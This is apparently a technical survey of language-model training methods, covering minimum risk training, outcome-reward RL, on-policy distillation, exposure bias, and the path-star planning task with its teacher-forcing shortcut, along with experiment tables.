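Training raises the probability of candidates whose loss is below the current risk and lowers that of the others. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly a candidate's weight depends on its probability under the model. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) sets $\alpha$ to 0.005, so a translation that is 22,000 times as probable as another gets only 1.05 times the weight.

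Minimum risk training always includes the human translation in its set of candidates, so the model has at least one good candidate to learn from, whereas MIXER's single sample may be poor. However, this means that some of the training prefixes still come from human translations. Minimum risk training improved significantly on teacher forcing for translation from Chinese to English and from English to French and German. Using more than 100 samples brought no significant further gain, but generating even up to 100 translations of every training sentence requires much more computation than teacher forcing.

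### Rewards for checkable answers

BLEU needs a reference text and may give a low score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and the reward is 1 if so and 0 otherwise. Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

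GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are correct, the baseline is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives correct answers an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones an advantage of −0.25, before any rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

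Training on whole generated sequences uses the model's own prefixes, so it should reduce exposure bias. Two earlier findings are consistent with this. In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, minimum risk training reduced hallucinations in translations of unfamiliar texts, and the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested mostly avoided self-conditioning. But in both cases the training objective changed along with the prefixes, so neither finding shows how much the prefixes contributed.

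Rewards can also teach a model something it had no examples of. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle whose input lists the links of two chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in one step for chains of every length, but a one-layer transformer can if it writes down each link on the way.

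Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, rewarded only for the final answer, learns to follow the chain link by link. A model that moves back and forth along the right chain would also earn the reward, because it eventually reaches the end. The proof requires enough easy questions that start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model's behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training. Experiments with Qwen models on mathematical problems were consistent with these results.

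The transformer in this proof has no worked solutions to imitate, so its improvement cannot come from reducing a mismatch between human prefixes and its own. It improves because rewards lead it to a procedure that works. Much of the progress of reasoning models may have the same cause, so their success is weak evidence that exposure bias had limited language models.

### A teacher that scores every token

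Distillation allows a better test, which keeps the source of guidance the same and changes which model generates the prefixes. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger or more specialized. In the traditional form, the teacher generates the training texts and the student learns from them by teacher forcing. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the texts and the teacher supplies the probability of each next token. This resembles DAgger with a language model as the expert, and the teacher can score a finished rollout in one parallel pass.

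Let $q$ be the teacher's probabilities and $s_t$ the prefix before token $t$. The usual loss on teacher prefixes is

$$L_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

and the usual loss on student prefixes is

$$L_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

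The formulas differ in the source of the text and the direction of the divergence. Forward KL, with the teacher first, mainly penalizes the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, with the student first, mainly penalizes the student for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The invented example below uses the prefix "The cat".

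| | "sat" | "ran" | "of" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The broad student has the lower forward KL, although it writes "The cat of" 40% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, which almost never writes "ran" but seldom makes a mistake. Huszár considered reverse KL, summed along whole texts, the ideal measure, and a teacher model, unlike human text, provides the probabilities needed to compute it.

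A developer can combine either direction with either kind of prefix, but many comparisons change both at once, so they cannot show which change helped.

Reverse KL on student text also leads back to the policy gradient. Each token now has its own advantage:

$$A_t=\log q(y_t\mid s_t)-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.7 and training makes the token less likely. Each token gets its own advantage, so a long answer provides thousands of training signals, while checking whether the answer is correct provides a single pass or fail.

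### GKD, MiniLLM and Thinking Machines

*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang et al., 2026) traces how these losses developed. MiniLLM (2024) minimizes reverse KL with a policy gradient. GKD (2024) balances the two directions of KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the teacher and the student each with a mixture of both. Both methods use the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every position. For an answer of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 1.5 billion probabilities per model. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab used only the probabilities of the tokens the student had written, as in the formula for $A_t$, reducing the number to 10,000 per model.

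Xing and colleagues tested versions of these losses with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training on the student's rollouts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.27% |
| Reverse KL on the written tokens, as at Thinking Machines | 46.79% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, adapted from GKD | 47.90% |
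| Forward KL on the teacher's most likely tokens | 1.40% |
| Trust region method | 49.85% |

The forward-KL student collapsed because its loss summed over only the teacher's most likely tokens, which gives a biased estimate of the full divergence. Like the other students, it trained on its own prefixes, so on-policy prefixes don't help if the loss is poor.

The trust region method addresses a weakness of the per-token advantage, which becomes very negative when the teacher assigns a token almost no probability. A few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues therefore keep a token's reverse-KL signal with probability $\min(q/p_\theta,1)$. For the remaining tokens, they use forward KL on the teacher's most likely choices, which is harmless as a supplement. They also use the teacher to generate the opening of some answers.

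### Evidence from low-precision models

The clearest evidence linking on-policy gains to exposure bias comes from models whose individual predictions are slightly degraded. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, slightly disturbs every prediction. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced three Qwen3 models to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits per parameter and retrained them by distillation on fixed texts, with the original full-precision models as a reference.

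How much ability the retrained models recovered depended on how much they had to write:

| Test | Typical length of the original model's answer | Share of original performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions, scored from the probabilities of given options | None | 86% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 130 tokens | 56% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 410 tokens | 27% |
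| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

Tests with longer answers are also harder, so length may not be the whole explanation. The smallest model provides more specific evidence. On MATH-500, 70% of its answers ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% for the original model, and 95% ran out of space before finishing, compared with 27%. The two versions stopped at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens and diverged only as the answers grew longer, as expected if errors accumulate.

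Chen and colleagues then trained the models on their own rollouts. In the smallest model, repetition fell to 17%, unfinished answers fell to 53%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. Across four models and both levels of precision, the models retained an average of 70% of their original performance on MATH-500, up from 35%. Further distillation on fixed texts, with the same corpora and number of updates, helped much less.

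This stage changed the prefixes and also rewarded correct final answers. The smallest model also learned from a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters instead of its own full-precision version with 0.6 billion. Exposure bias is a convincing explanation for the loops, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from reducing it.

### Teachers on unfamiliar prefixes

Teachers also have exposure bias, because they rarely encounter prefixes like those a weak student writes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They found that two teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, consistently gave a student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so training mostly made the student less likely to repeat what it had written.

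Part of this gap is unavoidable because the average of $\log p_\theta-\log q$ over the student's own samples is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative. Even a perfect teacher would, on average, assign the student's tokens a lower probability than the student does. Wang and colleagues also found that as the text got longer, a teacher's predictions after student prefixes moved further from its predictions after its own prefixes. However, a good teacher's predictions should change when the prefix contains different reasoning.

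*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives more direct evidence by having the teacher finish answers the student had started and measuring how often the final result was right. When the student's prefix was short, the teacher did much better than the student. As the prefixes grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's level, so a teacher that could solve the problem alone often couldn't correct an answer that had gone wrong.

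The same study found that a student with 0.6 billion parameters learned about as much from teacher scores on the first 30% of each answer as from scores on the whole answer, but almost nothing from scores on the last 30% alone. This fits poorly with a simple account of exposure bias, in which late prefixes are the least familiar and practice on them should help most. Early corrections may help more because they keep the student from going off track, while late ones depend on a teacher that is unreliable by then.

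A weighted version of on-policy distillation uses this finding. Each token's score receives the weight

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}$$

which starts at 1 and falls as disagreements between teacher and student add up. With a student of 4 billion parameters and a teacher of 30 billion, accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after ten updates was 49.3% with the weights and 42.4% without. At the end of training it was 49.7% and 48.0%, so the weights mainly made learning faster.

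Wang and colleagues intervene during writing instead. Their system works as follows:

1. The student writes a reasoning step, and the teacher computes the average probability of its tokens (a geometric mean).
2. If this falls below a threshold, the system looks back for the step at which the score dropped most sharply. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain, since several continuations may then be reasonable.
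3. The teacher writes a correction from the last sound prefix.
4. The system attaches the correction to the student's text after the mistake, with a transition between them, and the student trains on the result.

The student trains on examples of its own mistakes followed by a recovery, which are rare in ordinary teacher text. Reasoning performance improved by about 3% on average.

In *CV-OPD*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a blunter rule for models that answer questions about images: they leave out any example that the student gets wrong in all eight attempts. They also found that training on a student's own prefixes doesn't guarantee that it learns the intended skill. In an earlier method, the teacher received an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image, and the student learned to match its answers. When noise replaced that part of the image, the student's accuracy still rose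 from 42.9% before training to 48.7% after, so it had become better at answering without the evidence.

### Less exposure bias without sampling

Sampling from the student takes a lot of compute, and some methods reduce exposure bias while training only on teacher text. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) measures the bias as the student's loss on its own prefixes minus its loss on the teacher's, using the same forward KL for both. A student can train on the tokens the teacher wrote (hard labels) or on the teacher's full probabilities (soft labels). A mixture of the two worked better than soft labels alone, even though soft labels contain more information.

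Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher slightly worse on teacher prefixes, but its loss on its own prefixes still fell. The gap between the two losses must therefore have shrunk by more than the loss on teacher prefixes rose. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "bridges", where the next token has to be exact, from "gardens", where several tokens will do. Changing a plus to a minus ruins a derivation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" usually does no harm. Hard labels concentrate probability on one token, which is safer when the token has to be exact, while soft labels preserve variety when several would work.

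With unlimited data and forward KL, hard and soft labels lead to the same optimum, so the difference must come from limited data or limited student capacity. For a 3-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 52.5% with hard labels, 51.9% with soft labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture. A version with a penalty for risky tokens reached 55.2%. The fixed mixture also outperformed on-policy distillation by 1.43% with about a tenth of the training compute. Combining the mixture with on-policy distillation worked better than on-policy distillation with soft labels alone, which suggests that mixed labels and student prefixes each help.

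### Well-tuned training on teacher text

The strongest challenge to on-policy distillation is that many studies compared it with a weak alternative. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) repeated four published comparisons. They chose the learning rate separately for each method and kept only the teacher texts that reached a correct result. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score after training on teacher text, then the score after on-policy distillation.

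| Task | Published scores | Repeated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 25.7 / 31.2 | 32.1 / 32.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 18.7 / 25.3 | 22.3 / 25.1 |
| Simulated household tasks | 28.8 / 63.1 | 75.2 / 78.0 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 45.0 / 51.0 | 54.6 / 54.7 |

On-policy distillation still scored higher in every case, but the largest gap shrank from 34.3 points to 2.8. In three of the four cases, Xie and colleagues tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, so the absolute scores may be too high. This applies to both methods and is unlikely to explain why the gaps narrowed.

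Xie and colleagues avoided this weakness in their main experiment by using separate validation data. The experiment reproduced a common practice at AI companies, which train several experts from one base model and then merge their abilities into a single student that starts from the same base. It used four base models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and experts in areas such as mathematics, following instructions and online shopping. With the largest model, training on teacher text recovered 98.2% of the experts' gains in one set of tasks and 99.0% in another, while on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. On-policy distillation took 383 and 416 GPU-hours because the student had to keep writing new answers throughout training. Training on teacher text took 26 and 18, not counting the one-time computation needed to generate that text.

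DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 use on-policy distillation to combine expert models, while Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on text generated by its expert models.

Xie and colleagues also explain how teacher text can be enough despite the mismatch in prefixes. For losses summed over the whole answer, without filtering by correctness, they use Pinsker's inequality, as Xu and colleagues did, to show that

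$$\big|\text{teacher's success rate}-\text{student's success rate}\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\min(L_{\text{teacher}},L_{\text{student}})}{2}}$$

If the total loss on teacher prefixes is 0.02, the student's and teacher's success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, however long the answer is. This loss can become very small when the student starts from the same base as its teacher, because the student can then in principle match the teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues' bound on behavior cloning requires that such a match be possible, which is far more plausible for this student than for a model trained on human text. Rounding prevents low-precision students from copying the teacher exactly, which may explain why they gained so much from on-policy training.

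Xie and colleagues found a trade-off between training on teacher text and on-policy distillation when the student was much smaller than its teachers and so couldn't copy them exactly. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters, and the experts it learned from had 8 billion. Training on teacher text recovered 92.5% and 99.3% of the experts' gains on the two sets of tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered only 77.4% and 73.3%. But on benchmarks outside the experts' areas, the student trained on teacher text lost 9.2 and 14.8 points, while the on-policy student lost 2.3 and 3.3. On-policy training corrects only what the student already tends to write, which probably limits both how much it learns and how much it forgets.

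## Shortcuts learned under teacher forcing

A model with exposure bias may predict badly after prefixes it generated itself, even if it predicts well after correct ones. Teacher forcing can also make a model predict badly after correct prefixes, because the model learns a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without the intended reasoning. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with the path-star task, a small path-finding puzzle.

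### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node, from which several arms of equal length lead outward. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the graph only as a list of its nine edges in random order, for example 2 7, 4 5, 1 3, 10 6, 4 9, 8 2, 5 10, 9 1, 4 8. The question "4 7" follows the list and means that the model must give the arm that starts at 4 and ends at 7. The correct answer is 4 8 2 7. The numbers are random labels that change from graph to graph, so memorizing that 8 leads to 7 doesn't help.

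The puzzle is easy to solve backward. Only one edge ends in 7, and it begins at 2. The only edge that ends in 2 begins at 8, which is next to the start. But the answer has to begin at the start node, so the model must trace the whole arm internally before it writes the 8.

Teacher forcing turns this answer into four predictions:

| Correct prefix of the answer | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
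|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Copying the start node from the question |
| 4 | 8 | Finding out which arm ends in 7 |
| 4 8 | 2 | Finding the edge that begins with 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Finding the edge that begins with 2 |

Only the 8 requires planning, because the correct prefix reveals every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

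The shortcut also removes most of the training signal for planning. Without the prefix, the model could predict the 2 only by tracing one step back from 7, which would help it learn to trace the two steps back to 8. Once it has learned to look up the edge that begins with 8, its loss on the 2 is close to zero, so only the loss on the 8 still pushes it toward tracing.

A model that has learned only the lookup gives 9, 8 and 5 a probability of one third each. Its loss is 1.10 on that node and zero on the others, an average of 0.27 per token. Given correct prefixes, it predicts 83% of the tokens correctly, but it writes the right arm only a third of the time, or $1/d$ of the time with $d$ arms.

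Bachmann and Nagarajan also explain why the first choice is so hard to learn by itself. If the model can perform any of $C$ simple operations at each step, and tracing the arm takes $l$ steps, there are $C^l$ possible procedures, or 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. A procedure with one wrong step ends at an arbitrary node, so its loss is no lower than that of a procedure that is entirely wrong. Under these assumptions, they show that learning takes time exponential in $l$. They note an exception for models already biased toward repeating operations. Tracing an arm repeats the same operation, so such a model would have only ten procedures to try in this example.

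*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) relates the difficulty to learning parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer. The multiplication task that Kim and Suzuki analyzed is a form of parity, and there too the model learned quickly once it had the correct intermediate results.

### Hiding the correct prefix

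Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs with the same number and length of arms. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network that carries an internal state forward instead of using attention. All three scored at or below chance on the new graphs, although they fit the training data perfectly except on the graphs with the most arms.

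In a test for the shortcut, each model received a random neighbor of the start node as its first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that neighbor's arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the target.

Teacherless training blocks the shortcut by replacing the correct answer in the input with a row of identical placeholder tokens. The model must then predict every node from the graph and the question alone. It also receives placeholders at test time, so it never reads its own output. A third method keeps teacher forcing but reverses the answer to 7 2 8 4, which makes every step a simple lookup. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large with each method. Arm lengths include the start node.

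| Arms | Nodes per arm | Chance | Teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When teacherless training worked, the model learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it had learned to trace the arm backward. But with this method, the small transformer solved only the graphs with two arms of five nodes, and Mamba solved none. In most of these failures, the model could not fit even its training data, probably because there was no easy rule to learn.

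The difficult choice comes when the model has generated only the start node, so its own mistakes cannot affect that choice under either teacher forcing or teacherless training. Teacherless training also removes self-generated prefixes, but this cannot explain its success.

In another experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan reduced the answer to the first node after the start, which turns the task into classification. GPT-2 Large still performed at chance, with an accuracy of 50.2% for two arms and 18.9% for five. The first node alone therefore provides too little training signal to learn the choice, even without the lookup. The lookup does harm by using up the signal from the other nodes. The experiment also shows that a model can fail in this way even if it produces a single answer and never reads it back.

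The results extend modestly beyond graphs to three-digit addition, where the first digit of the sum can depend on a carry from the last. A small transformer learned addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse.

### An encoder that solved small graphs

Frydenlund tested whether teacher forcing was the cause. He trained small models on two million graphs with two to five arms of five nodes each, and ran each experiment 11 times with different random starting values. He counted a run as successful if the model wrote at least 95% of the arms correctly.

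Decoder-only models never succeeded when the edges were fully shuffled. Frydenlund wrote the solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers, and so showed that the models could in principle implement it. The program is complicated because a decoder can pass information only to later tokens, so its rules must differ depending on which of two connected edges is listed first.

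Frydenlund also found that the models were memorizing accidental patterns. The training data almost never contained the same graph with two different targets, so a model could associate the correct first node with any combination of numbers in the edge list. He therefore added copies of each graph with other targets. In the example, the same nine edges would appear once with target 7 and answer 8, and once with target 3 and answer 9, so only the target could explain the different answers.

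With these paired examples, the share of successful runs was as follows.

| Model | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoder and decoder | 9% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoder-only | 100% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Encoder-only, more layers | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The encoder-only model filled in blank answer positions, much as BERT fills in masked words, and had no classification head. It could produce the whole arm in one pass. Training left a random selection of the correct nodes visible, so the model sometimes had to predict the 2 without access to the 8, which prevented the lookup.

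This training method alone cannot explain the single-encoder model's success, because a model with separate encoders for the graph and the answer was trained the same way and did much worse. The reason may be that graph tokens in a single encoder can also attend to the answer positions, but Frydenlund leaves the question open. The encoder-decoder model's few successes are also important because it learned by ordinary teacher forcing.

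### Making the task learnable for decoders

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got decoder-only models to learn the task. The standard version still defeated them, even with only nine nodes and a constant supply of new graphs. Several changes to the training data each made small graphs learnable:

- hiding some of the correct nodes in the prefix or replacing them with random ones
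- choosing any node on the arm as the target
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

All of these keep next-token prediction and teacher forcing. The second shows most clearly why they work, because the model learns from easier questions the operation it has to repeat in harder ones. If the target given in the question about the example graph is 8, the model only has to copy it. If the target is 2, the model has to trace one step back, and if it is 7, two steps.

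This change leaves the shortcut fully available, since the correct prefix still reveals every node after the first. Frydenlund concludes that training doesn't need to block the shortcut as long as it includes easier versions of the same problem. In his account, the standard task fails because the prefix provides too much information, which hides the smaller problems within the full answer.

He also questions whether the task is about planning at all. In one variant, the model first had to list each arm's first and last nodes as a pair. It identified both sets of nodes but could not match them, and it learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Matching them requires no choice between arms, so the difficulty seems to be piecing together shuffled edges.

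None of the changes worked well on larger graphs, and the results depended heavily on training details. Choosing any node as the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions close to the original, so a researcher who tried it once could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

### Can next-token prediction learn to plan?

Frydenlund calls the claim that the task exposes a basic flaw in next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". "Extremely limited" seems fairer. His results refute the general claim that next-token prediction cannot learn planning, but the original experiments still show that a model can fit its training data perfectly without learning a rule its architecture can represent.

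Other methods succeed by giving the model information about later nodes. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied part of the path to a position before the first choice, so that the example answer might become 4 [2] 8 2 7. They used ordinary teacher forcing on a mixture of changed and unchanged examples. On graphs with five nodes per arm, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even with 20 arms and without an inserted node at test time. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50% without an inserted node, but rose to 91% when the model first generated one itself as a subgoal.

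In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the data unchanged but trained the model to predict several future tokens from each prefix. After the 4, for example, it had to predict both 8 and 2. With 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra token was enough for the model to solve graphs with two arms of five nodes, while next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy. The model still generated one token at a time when tested.

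They also tried a tree in which every node on the correct path branches again, so the prefix never gives away the next node. Next-token prediction now improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so removing the shortcut explains only part of the benefit. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction gives the first layer a separate training signal. That layer learns to attend to the target, and the second learns to step backward along the path from it. The method may also have a drawback. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that several kinds of multi-token training made predictions of the immediate next token worse.

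Larger models do better on the standard task, but not by much. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first node after the start, without written reasoning. A small transformer trained from scratch learned graphs with three nodes beyond the start on each arm, as in the example above, but failed with four, the length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest graphs. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, performed above chance up to seven.

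Each model was trained on a single arm length, so easier versions of the problem are not strictly necessary when arms are short, though they seem to matter more as arms get longer. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

Models struggle mainly with discovering the procedure. GPT-4o never learned to solve arms with six nodes beyond the start when it was trained on them directly, but after training on arms with five, it performed above chance on arms with up to eight. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward path as a chain of thought, the models could solve graphs that required 20 steps after 20 updates.

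It is unclear how far the fault extends to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, without testing it, that stories may be affected, because an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, while a model can predict the resolution from the scenes it has already received. Frydenlund doubts that the fault extends far beyond tasks with shuffled edges.

### Telling the two faults apart

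Failed learning and exposure bias can look the same because both produce a wrong answer that begins with one mistake. Thankaraj and colleagues list them together, writing that a wrong first node can lead to a cascade of errors. In the path-star task, however, the nodes after the mistake follow the edges correctly. If the model starts with 9, it goes on to 1 and 3, as the lookup rule requires.

The two faults also need different remedies. A system that checks each step and backtracks after a mistake can help a model that usually chooses well. It cannot help a model that has never learned to plan, except on a graph small enough that the system can find the right arm by trying them all.

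Researchers can distinguish the faults by measuring accuracy at the decisive token, once after correct prefixes and once after prefixes written by the model. The decisive token is the one that requires the intended reasoning and that the correct prefix does not reveal.

| Accuracy after correct prefixes | Accuracy after self-written prefixes | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Equally low | The model has not learned the rule |
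| High | Low | Exposure bias or errors carried forward |
| High | High | Neither |

In the path-star task, the decisive token is the first node after the start. The model copies the start node, so the ground-truth and model-generated prefixes are identical at that point, and accuracy is $1/d$ with either one. Frydenlund scored whole answers with both kinds of prefix and also found no difference. Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node and let the model generate the rest. It completed nearly all the arms correctly, even when they were 40 nodes long, so exposure bias did little harm.

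Averaging over all tokens would be misleading. In the three-arm example, a model that has learned only the lookup gets 83% of the tokens right after correct prefixes but 50% after its own prefixes. It follows the same rule equally well in both cases, even though the gap looks like exposure bias.

When the decisive token comes later, a real gap can have two causes. Suppose a model gives the right final answer 95% of the time when given a correct chain of thought and 60% of the time after writing its own. It has learned the last step, but its own reasoning may contain a false statement that leads to a wrong answer, or the text may be unlike anything in its training. To rule out the first cause, we can repeat the comparison using only the questions for which the model's own chain contains no mistakes. If accuracy is still lower after the model's own text, the unfamiliar prefixes are probably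 the cause.

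## Why a single-pass classifier has no exposure bias

Exposure bias can arise only when a model's output becomes part of its later input, so a model that gives a single answer cannot have it. Such a model can still learn a bad rule. GPT-2 Large's accuracy stayed at chance on path-star graphs even when it had to predict only one node.

### One step, one distribution

In the earlier logic example, a BERT-style classifier receives two premises and the statement "Tom is asleep", and outputs "true". Its training and test inputs come from separate parts of the same dataset. The software records each label but never adds it to an input, so the classifier's outputs cannot change its inputs, however good or bad its parameters are.

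In the notation of the regret analysis, the classifier takes one step, and the prefix at that step is the whole input. No output precedes it, so for every choice of parameters

$$d^{\,1}_{\theta}=d^{\,1}_{\text{data}}$$

The expected loss in use is then just the average error $\epsilon$ on inputs from the dataset. With $R(1)=\epsilon$, the measure of excess error that Arora and colleagues defined becomes

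$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(1)=\frac{\epsilon-1\cdot\epsilon}{1\cdot\epsilon}\times 100=0$$

The two ends of the regret bound, $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, also coincide when $T=1$.

A single-pass classifier's excess error is zero by definition, regardless of its accuracy. A classifier that labels every statement "true" is wrong on half of a balanced test, but its excess error is still zero. So is the excess error of a classifier that has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones.

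The same argument holds for a test with many questions. A classifier with a 1% error rate makes one error per 100 questions on average, because a wrong label on one question doesn't change the next question. A 100-token rollout with the same error rate per step when the preceding tokens are correct could contain far more errors.

Each of BERT's 12 layers works on the vectors that the layer below produces, both in training and at inference. Teacher forcing is impossible between layers because nobody has a correct set of vectors for layer six, for example, to substitute for the model's own. A classifier therefore uses its own intermediate results without creating a mismatch between training and inference.

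The argument also applies to the first token of any rollout. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 continued human-written openings, so exposure bias could affect only its second and later predictions.

### Feedback or attention

A BERT classifier differs from GPT-2 in that its attention is bidirectional and its output is never fed back in as input. Comparing systems that have only one of these features shows which one prevents exposure bias.

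*ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder to generate text. To continue "The cat sat", the model processes all three words with full attention, so "The" can attend to "sat", and predicts "down". The software appends this word and reprocesses the whole text, because the new word may change every earlier vector. A decoder avoids this repetition by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies a decoder's total attention work by four and ENTP's by eight. ENTP learns to predict the next token from prefixes of its training text but generates from prefixes containing its own words, so it can have exposure bias, as GPT-2 can.

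Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, did the reverse and trained a transformer with a causal mask as a classifier. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings in which ones outnumber zeros. The model processes a string from left to right, and a small head turns the last vector $h_n$ into a probability that the string belongs to the language:

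$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h_n+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The model accepts the string if $p$ is at least one half. Its attention is the same as GPT-2's, but it produces a single output, which is never fed back as input.

| | Output is final | Output becomes input |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional attention | BERT with a classification head | ENTP |
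| Causal attention | Transformer trained as a string classifier | GPT-2 |

Exposure bias is possible only in the right-hand column, whichever way the attention runs. An encoder-only classifier avoids it because it is a classifier.

### Classifying with a decoder

A large decoder-only model with a classification head can also classify in a single pass. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains such models with two heads. The classification head predicts the label from the vector of the last input token. Theаdditional head learns by teacher forcing to predict a sequence containing the question, a chain of thought written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the correct label. This second head is unused at test time, so the model generates no text. Teacher forcing alone therefore does not cause exposure bias, because this model never has to continue its own reasoning.

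The causal mask prevents a different mismatch between training and testing. During training, the chain of thought follows the question in the same sequence, but the last token of the question cannot attend to it, so the classification head uses only the question, as it does at test time. With bidirectional attention, the question's vectors would contain information from the chain of thought during training but not at test time. Xu and colleagues kept causal attention partly to prevent this leakage.

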